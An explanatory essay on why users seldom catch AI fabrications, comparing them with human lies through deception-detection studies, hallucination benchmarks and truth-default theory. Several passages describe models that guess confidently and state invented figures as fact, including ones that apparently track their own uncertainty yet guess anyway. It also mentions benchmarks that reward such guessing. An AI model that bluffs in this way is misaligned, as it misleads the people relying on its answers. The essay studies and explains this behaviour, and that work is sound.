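# Why users rarely catch AI fabrications: what deception-detection research explains

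## AI fabrications, human lies and how detection is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write a fluent answer to almost any question. Some of those answers contain facts, quotations or references that the model has made up, and many users do not notice. Researchers in psychology and communication have studied for decades how well people can tell when another person is lying. Their results might explain much of why users miss AI fabrications. How much they explain depends on how similar these fabrications are to human lies, and on what researchers count as detection.

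*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, illustrates its grading with a question about how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off when it burns, in million British thermal units (Btu). The correct answer is 24.8. The sample wrong answer is "28.0 million Btu per short ton", which has the correct unit, the single decimal place that the question asked for, and a size that few readers would have reason to doubt. If anything, it looks more careful than the sample correct answer, which is only the number.

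In deception research, a cue is a feature of a message or its delivery that people take as a sign of truth or falsehood. The figure 28.0 has no such feature, so a reader who wants to know whether it is right has to compare it with independent evidence, such as a table of fuel values. This is a correspondence check, and people often ask a chatbot so that they don't have to look for such a table.

Some false answers are visibly inconsistent. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reprints a real exchange from 2023 in which a user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy it would gain by being lifted to that height. The model described the same calculation for both cases but concluded that the energies differ. An attentive reader could notice that contradiction without looking up the physics.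 A figure, name, date or reference given on its own comes with no reasoning that a reader could check in this way.

### Four kinds of falsehood

A fabrication is false content that an AI system invents and presents as fact. The more common word is hallucination, but researchers often use it more broadly. Ren and colleagues, for instance, also apply it to answers that miss the user's request. One of their examples is a reply that describes amphetamine to someone who asked how to make it, even though everything in the part they quote could be true.

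A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead, while an honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes. Misinformation is broader than either. Anqi Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, defines it as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause, and reserves "disinformation" for the intentional kind. A lie, an honest error and an AI fabrication can therefore all spread the same misinformation.

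Some AI errors are hard to classify. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao treats this as a hallucination, but it is doubtful that it counts as one under the narrower definition, since the system was repeating someone else's joke. The difference matters to users who want to check a claim, because the bee story has a source page where they may see that it is satire, while an invented figure has no source page.

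### Why models fabricate

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. Developers set those probabilities by training the model on vast amounts of text. In the coke example, countless reference-style sentences make it nearly certain that a number with a unit will follow. If the training text contained the figure often enough, the model will probably write 24.8. If the figure appeared once or never, the model may write another number of a plausible size, and the sentence will read just as smoothly. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls such systems "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

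Letting a model search the web helps, but the model can also repeat false claims it finds there, as in the bee example. Shao also attributes fabrications to errors and gaps in the training data, and to output filters that struggle to catch subtle mistakes.

Jackson and colleagues, following an argument by Kalai and colleagues, point out that most tests of AI models reward guessing. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of getting a question right, and the test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess then earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. AA-Omniscience takes away a point for each wrong answer in its main index. A guess there earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points on average, so guessing is better only when the model is more likely right than wrong. Developers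 who tune their models towards scores that don't penalise wrong answers will tend to get models that guess.

### What a lie has and a fabrication usually lacks

A coke merchant might tell a buyer that his product yields 28.0 when he believes the true figure is 24.8. He intends to mislead the buyer, wants a better price, and has reason to fear being found out. All of this gives the buyer possible clues. The merchant may let the true figure slip, or contradict what he told somebody else last week. Buyers know that sellers exaggerate, so they can see his motive. People also expect his fear to show in his voice or face, though whether it does is a question for experiments.

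When a language model produces the same figure, it usually has no belief about the figure and no motive, such as selling coke, to misstate it. Shao writes that such falsehoods arise without "explicit belief systems, epistemic intent, or communicative goals". The model's tone can be the same whether its answer is right or wrong. A fabrication is not quite an honest error either, because an honest error also requires a belief.

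Shao's claim that AI lacks the awareness to recognise a hallucination goes too far, however. Jackson and colleagues instruct every model in their test to answer only if it is confident, and some models now do this very well. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it fails to get right, and on the rest it abstains or gives a partly correct answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Something in the model must track which questions it can't answer. If such a model guesses anyway, the nearest human parallel may be a student bluffing in an oral exam, who believes the answer neither true nor false, although the student, unlike the model, has a grade to lose and may blush.

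When a person tells a model to deceive, however, the belief, intent and motive behind the deception are that person's. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A political consultant had created it with AI tools, as Shao recounts in an earlier version of the essay, *Beyond Misinformation* (2025).

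To collect false answers quickly, some researchers instruct a model to write answers that sound plausible but are wrong. Ren and colleagues list several test sets made this way and argue that these answers differ from the errors models make in ordinary use. If participants in an experiment fail to spot such answers, the experiment has measured how well a model deceives on request. Its accidental errors may be easier or harder to spot.

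### Two questions that people confuse

Recognizing machine-written text is a different skill from recognizing false statements, and someone good at one may not be good at the other. Chatbot users already know that a machine wrote the reply. The same model could give one user the correct figure, 24.8, and another the wrong one, 28.0, and a perfect detector of machine writing would flag both. It would not flag 28.0 if a human clerk had misread a table and written it.

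In the New Hampshire call, the question of whether AI produced the message overlapped with the question of whether it was true, because much of the falsehood lay in who seemed to be speaking. This is typical of deepfakes and may be one reason people confuse the two questions. They are separate for a written answer about fuel, law or medicine. An "AI-generated" label shows only who wrote the text, and Shao reports that studies of such labels find mixed effects on how accurate readers think a text is.

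### Counting what readers catch

Suppose two people read the same 100 answers, 10 of which are fabrications. The base rate, meaning the share of all messages that are false, is 10%. One reader believes every answer. The other is suspicious by nature and correctly identifies more than half of the fabrications.

| 90 true answers, 10 fabrications | Trusting reader | Doubting reader |
|---|---|---|
| True answers judged true | 90 | 72 |
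| True answers judged false (false alarms) | 0 | 18 |
| Fabrications judged true (missed) | 10 | 4 |
| Fabrications judged false (caught) | 0 | 6 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 78% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 60% |

The catch rate is the share of false messages that a person recognises as false. The trusting reader has a catch rate of zero but still judges 90 out of 100 answers correctly, 12 more than the doubting reader. The doubting reader scores lower because of false alarms, which are true messages that a person judges false. Of the 24 answers this reader rejects, 18 are true, so three-quarters of any follow-up checks would find no error.

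Truth bias is the tendency to judge more messages true than are true. The trusting reader shows this bias by calling 100 answers true when only 90 are. The doubting reader calls only 76 true, which shows the opposite, less common bias.

Overall accuracy also depends on the base rate. If a researcher made half of the 100 answers false, the trusting reader's accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%, even if this person read them in the same way. Truth-default theory, an account of why people believe what they hear, includes a formula for this relation. An accuracy figure is therefore nearly useless for judging whether people would catch a fabrication unless the catch rate, false alarms and base rate are reported with it.

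All of these measures assume that somebody knows which answers are false, but even people looking for errors can disagree about that. Ren and colleagues had three trained annotators, all with degrees in computing-related fields, mark the hallucinations in the same 200 conversations. Their agreement was 0.591 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A score at that level is usually called "moderate".

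### How common fabrication is in late 2026

The widest comparison of current models comes from AA-Omniscience, and its headline figures are easy to misread. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol one of 55%, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier the firm had put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. It does not follow that 59% of what Astra writes is false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, defines the rate as

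incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

That fraction measures how often a model guesses wrongly among only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so a model that knows a lot can have a high rate while making few mistakes overall.

Multiplying each rate by the share of questions a model didn't answer correctly gives the share of all questions it got wrong, which is closer to a base rate. Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers are 11% of the remaining 42%, or between four and five in every hundred questions. Argon gets 48% right and about 2% wrong. For Opus 5.5, the firm reports a net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), which together with its 50% rate implies roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra also answers about two-thirds correctly (the firm ranks its accuracy second only to that of Claude Fable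 5.2), it gets about 20% wrong. The range therefore shrinks from 4% to 59% down to about 2% to 20% of all questions. Leaving out honest refusals raises the share of wrong answers a little, to about one in five for Opus 5.5.

Jackson and colleagues designed these questions to be answerable only by an expert in the field, screened them against leading models, and gave the models no web search. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the current set. People ask chatbots many easier questions, often with web search on, and the rate for those should be lower. Shao cites a finding by Volk and colleagues that only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were hallucinated on topics where scientists broadly agree.

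OpenAI's own numbers are far lower too. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found a hallucination rate of 4.2% in the early copies and 2% about three hours later. The same model scores 50% on AA-Omniscience. A gap that wide must come mostly from differences in the tests' questions and in what they count, so users can learn very little from a rate without its definition.

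Older figures are a poor guide to current models. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 real replies, but the conversations date from April to August 2023, and only 157 of the 251 faulty replies contradicted a fact about the world. Results on AA-Omniscience have changed a lot in a single year. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or about half of all questions. The current version of the test has dropped questions that had become too easy, so comparing that result with the scores of today's models probably understates the improvement.

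Fewer fabrications do not make each one easier to catch. Axios warns that people may stop checking once AI is accurate often enough, and the table of 100 answers helps explain why. A reader who believed every answer Argon gave to those expert questions would be right about 96% of the time but would catch none of the fabrications.

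## Studies of how people detect lies told by people

To measure how well people detect lies, researchers have to know which statements are false, so they usually arrange the lies themselves. They instruct some volunteers, the senders, to lie or tell the truth, for instance about an opinion or something they have just done. Other volunteers, the judges, watch, hear or read the statements and decide which are lies.

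For *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) had 14 people each tell an interviewer about two bad experiences, such as an accident or a crime, one real and one invented. The researchers could confirm which was real because their assistants knew the interviewees. Each of 246 participants then received eight of these 28 statements, four true and four invented, as videos, sound recordings or transcripts. They rated each statement's credibility from 1 to 10 and then had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive".

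The participants had only the videos to judge from, which lasted about a minute and a half on average. They couldn't question the sender or look anything up. They knew that some statements might be lies because the researchers asked them about it every time. In ordinary conversation or chatbot use, nobody asks people whether the last sentence was true.

### An average of 54%

The best-known summary of these experiments is *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 206 reports with 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each saw 16 strangers speak for about 52 seconds. On average, judges classified 54% of the messages correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised about 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

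Judges caught 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truths for lies. Random guessing would have caught about half of the lies. The judges caught slightly fewer because of truth bias, which led them to call about 56% of all messages true, although in most experiments only half were.

The average accuracy of 54% is very stable. Averages for single groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but they varied most where there were few judgements, and the experiment with the most judgements (10,304) had an average of 54.3%. Groups that caught more lies usually also mistook more truths for lies, so they differed mainly in how suspicious they were. A warning that only makes people more suspicious could likewise lead them to catch more falsehoods and raise more false alarms.

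People detect lies slightly better than chance. On average, judges' ratings of truths and lies differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. Bond and DePaulo point out that this is larger than most effects that social psychologists study, but it is too small for people to rely on their judgment when a single statement matters.

Nearly all of these experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies, which is far from normal life. If the same judges met 100 statements of which only 10 were lies, and judged them in the same way, they would catch about five lies and reject about 35 truths. Their overall accuracy would rise to 60%, but only one in eight of the statements they rejected would be a lie. People who expect few lies would probably reject fewer statements than this calculation assumes, and so catch fewer lies as well. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a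 reanalysis of the same data, focuses on the implications of the 50–50 split. Bond and DePaulo suspect that laboratory experiments understate everyday trust, since they force people to consider whether a statement is a lie, which people would normally not do.

Another common criticism is that the lies in these studies are trivial. A student who misstates an opinion for course credit has much less to fear than a suspect in a police interview. Researchers have responded by studying murderers' lies and other serious deceptions, and Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy for high-stakes lies also stays within a few points of 50%. People with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest whether they were lying or telling the truth. This criticism matters less for a comparison with AI. A language model has no fear of being found out, so the student's lie is probably the closer parallel.

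The medium has little effect on how accurately people detect lies. Judges who saw a silent video were right about 50.5% of the time, those who only heard the sender 53%, and those who got both 54%. In experiments that compared media directly, judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who heard the sender, and Bogaard and colleagues also found no reliable difference between video, sound and text. Any useful cues seem to lie mostly in what people say and how they sound, so the lack of a face is unlikely to explain why chatbot users miss fabrications.

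Being part of the conversation may matter more. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who had talked with the sender called 65% of the messages true, compared with about 55% for onlookers, and controlled experiments found a difference in the same direction. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to people's reluctance to imply that the person in front of them is a liar. Chatbot users are also in a conversation, but they can doubt the chatbot without insulting anyone. If this reluctance is the main reason for the extra trust, users should doubt chatbots more readily than they doubt people.

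Newer studies also put people's accuracy near chance. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had people and language models make nearly 1,000 judgements. The people were right 50–53% of the time and called 59–64% of the statements true. The models called 67–99% true, which is a reason to be cautious about asking one model whether another is telling the truth. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), people judging without help were right 46% of the time, and fewer than half of their accusations were correct. Adults seem to do no better with children. A 2017 meta-analysis, summarised in Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, found that both professionals and laypeople were generally no better than chance.

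### Wrong cues or weak cues

People might be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few good signs to find. If the first explanation is correct, teaching people the right signs should help a lot.

In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, the sign of lying that people mentioned most often was looking away. Liars don't reliably look away. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues pooled 120 studies of 158 possible cues and found that nearly three-quarters of the cues, including fidgeting and blushing, had no relation to lying. Liars did have slightly higher voices, give fewer details and tell stories that were somewhat less plausible and less logical.

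However, people may not judge by the signs they name in a survey. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the cues that correlate with lying to the cues that correlate with being judged a liar. Liars give somewhat fewer details (r = −0.20), and people are right to distrust accounts with few details, as they do (r = −0.37). Eye contact correlated only weakly with being judged a liar (r = −0.15), despite what people say about it.

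Hartwig and Bond used a framework called the lens model, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts. Leaving out anything that the measured cues don't capture, it comes to

accuracy ≈ *V* × *C* × *M*.

*V* is how well the cues, combined in the best way, predict whether the sender is lying. *C* is how consistently the judge's verdicts follow from the cues, and *M* is how closely the judge's use of the cues matches the best use. All three are correlations, with a maximum of 1. Even a judge who uses every cue perfectly, with a *C* and an *M* of 1, can't be more accurate than *V*. Expressed as a correlation, the average accuracy in Bond and DePaulo's data is only about 0.2.

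Hartwig and Bond found a very close match between the cues people used to judge whether someone was lying and the cues that actually distinguished lies from truths. Judges were limited mainly by how weak those cues were. Giving people lists of signs to look for can therefore add little, and it is more useful to make liars and truth tellers behave more differently, for instance by asking better questions.

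If people miss lies because the signal is weak, and not because they watch the eyes, then switching to text should not help them. They should do just as badly with any source, including an AI, whose false statements look like its true ones. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis, the impressions most closely tied to disbelief were incompetence (0.59) and ambivalence (0.49), and a fluent, definite answer gives neither impression.

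The cues may be even weaker than published results suggest. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a median difference between liars and truth tellers of 0.1 standard deviations across 88 behavioural cues, so the two groups overlap by 96%. In *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019), Luke argued that published cues "may be highly exaggerated". One possible reason is that researchers who code statements for cues can count and analyse them in many ways, some of which can produce a difference where there is none (*Reproducibility in lie detection research*, 2025).

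### Training, experience and talent

Weak cues would also explain why training people to detect lies has had disappointing results. After 11 September 2001, the United States spent about $900 million on a programme that taught airport staff to screen passengers for 92 cues. According to Verschuere and colleagues, such programmes have had limited success. A 2016 meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues found that training people to judge from behaviour alone raises accuracy only a little.

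Bogaard and colleagues tested what people know about the signs of a lie by asking them about 17 features of what people say, such as contradictions or the amount of detail. The average participant was right about five or six. Participants who knew more rated true statements as slightly more credible, but they were no better than the others at rating invented ones.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help either. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts, such as police officers, judges and auditors, assessed the same messages as non-experts, and the experts were no more accurate. Across the wider literature, experts were somewhat more sceptical than non-experts.

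A talent for detecting lies, if it exists, is hard to measure. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018), judges who did well on some statements did not reliably do well on others (a reliability of 0.15, where 1 would be perfect). The people making the statements differed much more consistently in how easy they were to catch (0.94). A chatbot that states true and false answers in the same tone would be an extreme case of a speaker who is hard to read.

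In *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (2016), ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney propose that people notice lies unconsciously but hold back from saying so because a false accusation can have bad consequences. In one experiment they cite, participants watched people lie or tell the truth, then saw the same faces flash by too briefly to notice. They were faster to sort words about lying after seeing a liar's face, and words about honesty after seeing an honest person's face.

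Timothy Levine, who developed truth-default theory, objects in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* (2019) that researchers judge unconscious and direct lie detection by different standards. They count a small but statistically significant difference in reaction times as success, but 54% accuracy in direct judgments as failure. That 54% is also highly significant, with an effect of 0.41 standard deviations, so an unconscious measure would need a larger effect to show that it is better. Ten Brinke and colleagues accept that the reaction-time effects are modest. Even if unconscious detection is better, it depends on cues that the liar gives off, and an invented fuel value may give off none.

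### What judges can do with context

People judge much more accurately whether someone is lying when they have information from outside the message. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) reviews the main experiments. In eight experiments by Blair and colleagues (2010), judges who saw only the sender's behaviour were right 57% of the time, compared with 75% for judges who also had information about the context. Judges can check the message against such information.

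Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) told some judges whether the sender had an incentive to lie. Judges who saw only the sender's behaviour were right 51% of the time, those who also knew the incentives 76%, and those who knew only the incentives 97%. Seeing the sender seems to have distracted judges from the incentives, which were a much better clue.

These percentages depend on how good the clue is. For judges to reach 97% from incentives alone, the incentives in that experiment must have predicted the lies almost perfectly, and real motives rarely do. Motives also help little in detecting AI fabrications, which usually have no motive behind them. Knowledge of the subject would help, as it did in Blair's experiments, but chatbot users have to supply for themselves the context that the researchers provided there.

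### Judging by a single cue

Verschuere and colleagues tried to improve people's judgements without giving them any outside information. They told people to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was, which they considered the best available cue. In the early studies, the statements were alibis written by students. Some students described what they had really done during 15 minutes on campus, while others had staged the theft of an exam and made up ordinary activities to hide it. One group of readers used any method they liked to judge how truthful the alibis were. Another group rated only how detailed the alibis were and was told nothing about lying.

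Free judgements barely separated true alibis from false ones, but ratings of how detailed each alibi was separated them well. When the researchers averaged all readers' ratings of each alibi and applied a cut-off from one study to the next, detail ratings classified 65–67% of the alibis correctly, compared with 50–52% for free judgements. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, so a single reader would probably do worse.

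In another of the nine studies, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face, scored the detail of each account from 0 to 10, and believed every account that scored at least 6. They correctly judged 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. This is far above the usual average, but the study included only 44 interviews.

Two further studies compared using detail alone with using four cues, including detail. Zickfeld and Elbæk repeated both studies with 549 participants in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (2025). Some participants also received an explicit rule for turning their detail score into a verdict.

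| Correct judgements | Detail only, no rule | Detail only, explicit rule | Four cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Study 8 | 58.9% | – | 54.3% |
| Original Study 9 | – | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Replication | 62.4% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Without the explicit rule, the advantage of the single cue disappeared. With the rule, it shrank from about seven percentage points to three. Zickfeld and Elbæk count the result with the rule as a successful replication, but their Bayes factor of 1.23 means the data fit a difference only slightly better than no difference. All three groups in the replication still did better than the usual 54%. Directing people's attention to the content may explain this, whether they use one cue or four, but the replication had no group that judged freely for comparison.

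The cue has held up better than the rule. *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?* (2025), a replication of a different interviewing study, again found that truth tellers gave more detailed and more plausible accounts than liars. It found no evidence that asking people to describe a route backwards helps interviewers expose liars.

The verifiability approach, which is closely related to the detail rule, assumes that honest people mention details someone could check, such as a card payment or a named witness, because they want others to be able to confirm their story. It also assumes that liars avoid such details because a check could expose the lie. When Verschuere and colleagues had readers rate only how checkable the alibis were, the averaged ratings classified 69–70% of them correctly.

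Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave language models the literature on this approach and on six other theories and had them judge 700 statements. The models were right 54.5% of the time with this literature and 54.6% without it. The verifiability literature made them call fewer statements true, only about a third.

Verschuere and colleagues tested the detail rule on lies that people told on instruction, about recent events that a truth teller would remember well, and they note that a liar with more at stake could add details. A language model can add details easily. An invented reference with an author, a year and a page number is rich in detail and easy to check in principle, and under the verifiability approach a detail counts if someone could check it, even if no one does. A reader who applied either rule to a chatbot's answer could trust a fabrication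 more as a result.

### How people catch lies in daily life

In 2002 Park and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and say how they found out. Few had noticed anything in the liar's behaviour. Most had heard from someone else, found physical evidence, known something that contradicted the lie, or received a confession. They often learned the truth hours, weeks or months later.

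Other researchers have since found the same pattern, including among police and customs officers. Sánchez and colleagues report that across the four studies available in 2019, 82% of the indicators people mentioned were non-behavioural and 17% were behavioural. Sánchez and Masip did not find this difference in a study published the following year. Masip and Herrero (2015) first asked participants how lies can be detected in general, then asked about a lie they had caught. Participants mostly named behaviour in their first answer and evidence in their second, so their own experience had apparently not changed their general beliefs.

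People asked to recall a single lie may choose a dramatic one, so for ten weeks Sánchez and colleagues had students fill in an online survey whenever they felt they had discovered a lie that someone had told them face to face. Twenty-five students reported 67 lies. They had discovered 41 of these (61%) without having suspected anything.

In an invented example of how this happens, Lucy tells her boyfriend John that she has to study all weekend, and John believes her until he sees a photograph of her at a party on Saturday night. Of the 58 indicators that exposed the unexpected lies, 83% were non-behavioural. Physical or documentary evidence was the most common kind, followed by contradictions with something the student already knew.

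The students discovered the other 26 lies after becoming suspicious, and behaviour played a larger part in these discoveries. About a third of their strategies for confirming a suspicion involved watching or provoking behaviour, and 42% of the indicators they mentioned were behavioural. The strategies they rated most useful were still mainly non-behavioural (14 of 19). Across all 67 lies, about two-thirds of the indicators were non-behavioural, less than the 82% in the earlier studies.

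The students often discovered lies late, though less so than people in Park's study. They detected 43% of the lies within ten minutes and 21% only after two days or more.

These figures are limited because they rest on what the students believed were lies, which nobody verified. The sample was small, and taking part may have made the students more alert. More importantly, people tend to say they "discovered" a lie only once they have proof. A student who correctly suspects a nervous friend of lying but never confirms it has no discovery to report. The method therefore somewhat overcounts lies discovered through evidence relative to those detected from behaviour, and the 82% can't show how often a hunch about someone's behaviour would have been right.

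Studies of caught lies also can't show what share of lies people catch, because nobody knows how many the participants missed. The diary study gives a rough indication: its participants each detected about one lie every four weeks on average, including four students who said they had discovered none. Other research suggests that people tell one or two lies a day on average, although a few prolific liars tell many of them. Sánchez and colleagues conclude that many lies go undetected when nothing happens to reveal them.

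John caught Lucy's lie by chance, when a photograph happened to reach him. A buyer who got 28.0 for coal coke from a chatbot might also come across the correct value by chance, for example on a supplier's data sheet. But many of the facts people ask chatbots about will never come up again.

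## Truth-default theory, its rivals and what they predict for AI

The students in the diary study had not suspected most of the lies they later discovered. According to truth-default theory, this is normal because people believe messages without deciding to, and the possibility that a message is false doesn't cross their minds.

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine traces the idea to his first experiment as a graduate student. He and a colleague tried to make people suspicious, but even the more suspicious participants leaned towards belief. At first he blamed lazy or flawed thinking. He later came to see trust as useful, because most people are honest most of the time, and dropped "bias" from the theory's planned name.

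### From belief to detection

The theory starts from the claim that most communication is honest, because people lie only when the truth would get in the way of something they want. When Levine and two colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, the most common answer was none. Levine thinks that instead of people evolving to be good at detecting lies, societies found an easier solution, which is to discourage lying. Parents teach children not to lie, and every major religion and most legal systems forbid deception.

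When most messages are honest, people save a lot of effort by believing them without a second thought. Such automatic belief goes further than truth bias, which researchers measure by asking people to judge whether messages are honest. Someone in the truth-default state makes no such judgment, because the question hasn't come up. David Clare and Levine had participants hear true and false statements, some of them implausible, and write down what they were thinking. When nobody had mentioned lying beforehand, fewer than 5% brought up honesty or deception. Some may have had a passing doubt and not written it down, but the figure is still very low.

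*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives another example from psychology laboratories. Researchers sometimes have an assistant pose as an ordinary participant. The real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the lie is close to zero, whereas people asked to look for lies are right 54% of the time.

According to truth-default theory, people begin to doubt only when prompted by one of five kinds of trigger: a suspected motive for lying, a manner that seems dishonest, a contradiction within the message, a conflict with something the listener knows, or a warning from a third party. In *When to believe lies*, Levine mentions having written a book, then remarks that most readers won't have wondered until that sentence whether he really wrote it. The remark raises a small doubt, but he expects few readers to take it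 seriously because he has no reason to invent the book.

A weak trigger may have no effect. Suppose a colleague tells the coke buyer from the earlier example that the merchant exaggerates. If the remark is strong enough to cross a first threshold, the buyer suspends belief and starts looking for evidence. Concluding that the merchant lied takes enough evidence to cross a second, higher threshold. A buyer who finds nothing will eventually go back to believing the figure of 28.0. Evidence can also cross either threshold much later, as when John saw the photograph of Lucy at the party.

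The last claim is that accurate detection depends on outside evidence or a confession, and hardly ever on watching the speaker. Good questions can help produce both. In one study, experts who could question suspected cheaters freely were right more than 90% of the time. But seeing a speaker answer questions doesn't by itself make people better at telling truth from lies. It makes them believe the speaker more, which Levine calls the probing effect in *Deception and Deception Detection*.

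### The arithmetic of believing everything

In 2001 Hee Sun Park and Levine published a formula for how accuracy depends on the base rate:

accuracy = P(judged true | true) × share true + P(judged false | false) × share false.

P(judged true | true) is the probability that a person judges a message true when it is true. P(judged false | false) is the catch rate. In Bond and DePaulo's data these averaged 61% and 47%. If half of the messages are false, accuracy is

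0.61 × 0.50 + 0.47 × 0.50 = 0.54.

If only 5% are false, it is

0.61 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60.

Someone who believes everything, like the trusting reader in the table of 100 answers, catches nothing but has an accuracy of

1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95.

The formula is correct as arithmetic, but experiments can test its assumption that the two probabilities stay the same when the base rate changes. If they stay the same, accuracy should rise in a straight line as the share of true messages grows, in this example from 47% when every message is false to 61% when every message is true. Levine and his colleagues have found that accuracy does rise in proportion, including in experiments where the judge and the speaker talk to each other.

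The formula can also show when believing everything is better than trying to judge. Let *s* be the share of true messages, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of true messages that a judge wrongly rejects. Believing everything gives an accuracy of *s*, while judging gives (1 − *f*)*s* + *c*(1 − *s*). Belief therefore wins when

*s* > *c* / (*c* + *f*).

For the average judge, with *c* = 0.47 and *f* = 0.39, the break-even point is about 0.55. When more than about 55% of messages are true, people will be right more often if they believe everything than if they judge as participants do in experiments.

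This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but Levine recommends trust only where being fooled does little harm. Suppose that believing a falsehood costs *k* times as much as rejecting a truth. Believing everything is then the cheaper policy as long as

*k* < *fs* / (*c*(1 − *s*)).

If 5% of messages are false, the limit is about 16. A wrong shop opening time probably does less harm than that, and a false reference in a court filing probably does much more.

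Warnings make people catch more lies but also reject more truths, and Levine reports that the gains and losses average out. They do so only when half of the messages are false. Suppose a warning makes people accept 51% of true messages instead of 61%, and catch 57% of false ones instead of 47%. Accuracy stays at 54% if half of the messages are false, as in the laboratory, but if only 5% are false, it falls from 60% to 51% because people reject 19 additional truths for every additional falsehood they catch.

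Some researchers think distrust does even more damage. In two experiments by Stel and colleagues (2020), distrustful participants rated truth tellers as more deceptive than liars, by 0.89 and 2.09 standard deviations. The researchers attributed this partly to false beliefs about cues such as blinking and looking away. Levine finds effects of this size implausible, because these cues hardly differ between liars and truth tellers, and a useless cue can't make people consistently wrong. He suspects that the few speakers in the experiments were unusual. Stel and van Dijk (2021) maintain in *Response* that distrust lowered accuracy for both truths and lies. Levine's objection to the size of the effect is convincing, but distrust could still do some smaller harm.

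### Rival explanations

Levine took part of his theory from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who went further and argued that understanding a statement already involves believing it, and that people can reject it only in a second step. This view is called "Spinozan", after the philosopher Spinoza. Its defenders compare belief to the anger people can feel at a rock even though they know it has done nothing wrong. If Gilbert is right, a warning can lead a chatbot user to reconsider 28.0 but can't stop the user from believing it at first.

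In *ALIED*, Street (2015) reviews evidence against Gilbert's account. In some experiments, people processed a denial, such as "the eagle is not in the sky", faster than the matching affirmation, and without effort. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) suggest that the evidence for Gilbert's account comes from situations in which people have no background knowledge and the statements are uninformative. Such evidence only weakly supports a general theory of belief. But someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in a similar situation, so Gilbert's account could still fit chatbot users fairly well.

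Street's own theory, the Adaptive Lie Detector account (ALIED), treats belief as an informed guess. People prefer to use evidence about the particular statement, which he calls individuating information. In an example from Sánchez and colleagues, Mark tells Lara that he has never been to France, but she has seen a picture of him next to the Eiffel Tower. Without such evidence, Lara would rely on more general knowledge, for instance that people are usually honest and that Mark is too, and guess that he is telling the truth.

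The same process can lead people to guess that a statement is false. Police officers, who expect many people to lie to them, tend to judge statements as lies. Street cites studies in which people who expected falsehoods rejected statements as quickly as others accepted them. In another experiment, suspicious people judged about as many statements to be lies with a demanding second task as without one. Neither result would be expected if belief were automatic and doubt took extra effort.

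Two further experiments support the idea that people are guessing. Street and Richardson found that truth bias shrank when participants could answer "unsure". In a 2016 experiment that Sánchez and colleagues describe, Street and others found that people relied more on general knowledge as the clues about a particular statement became less informative.

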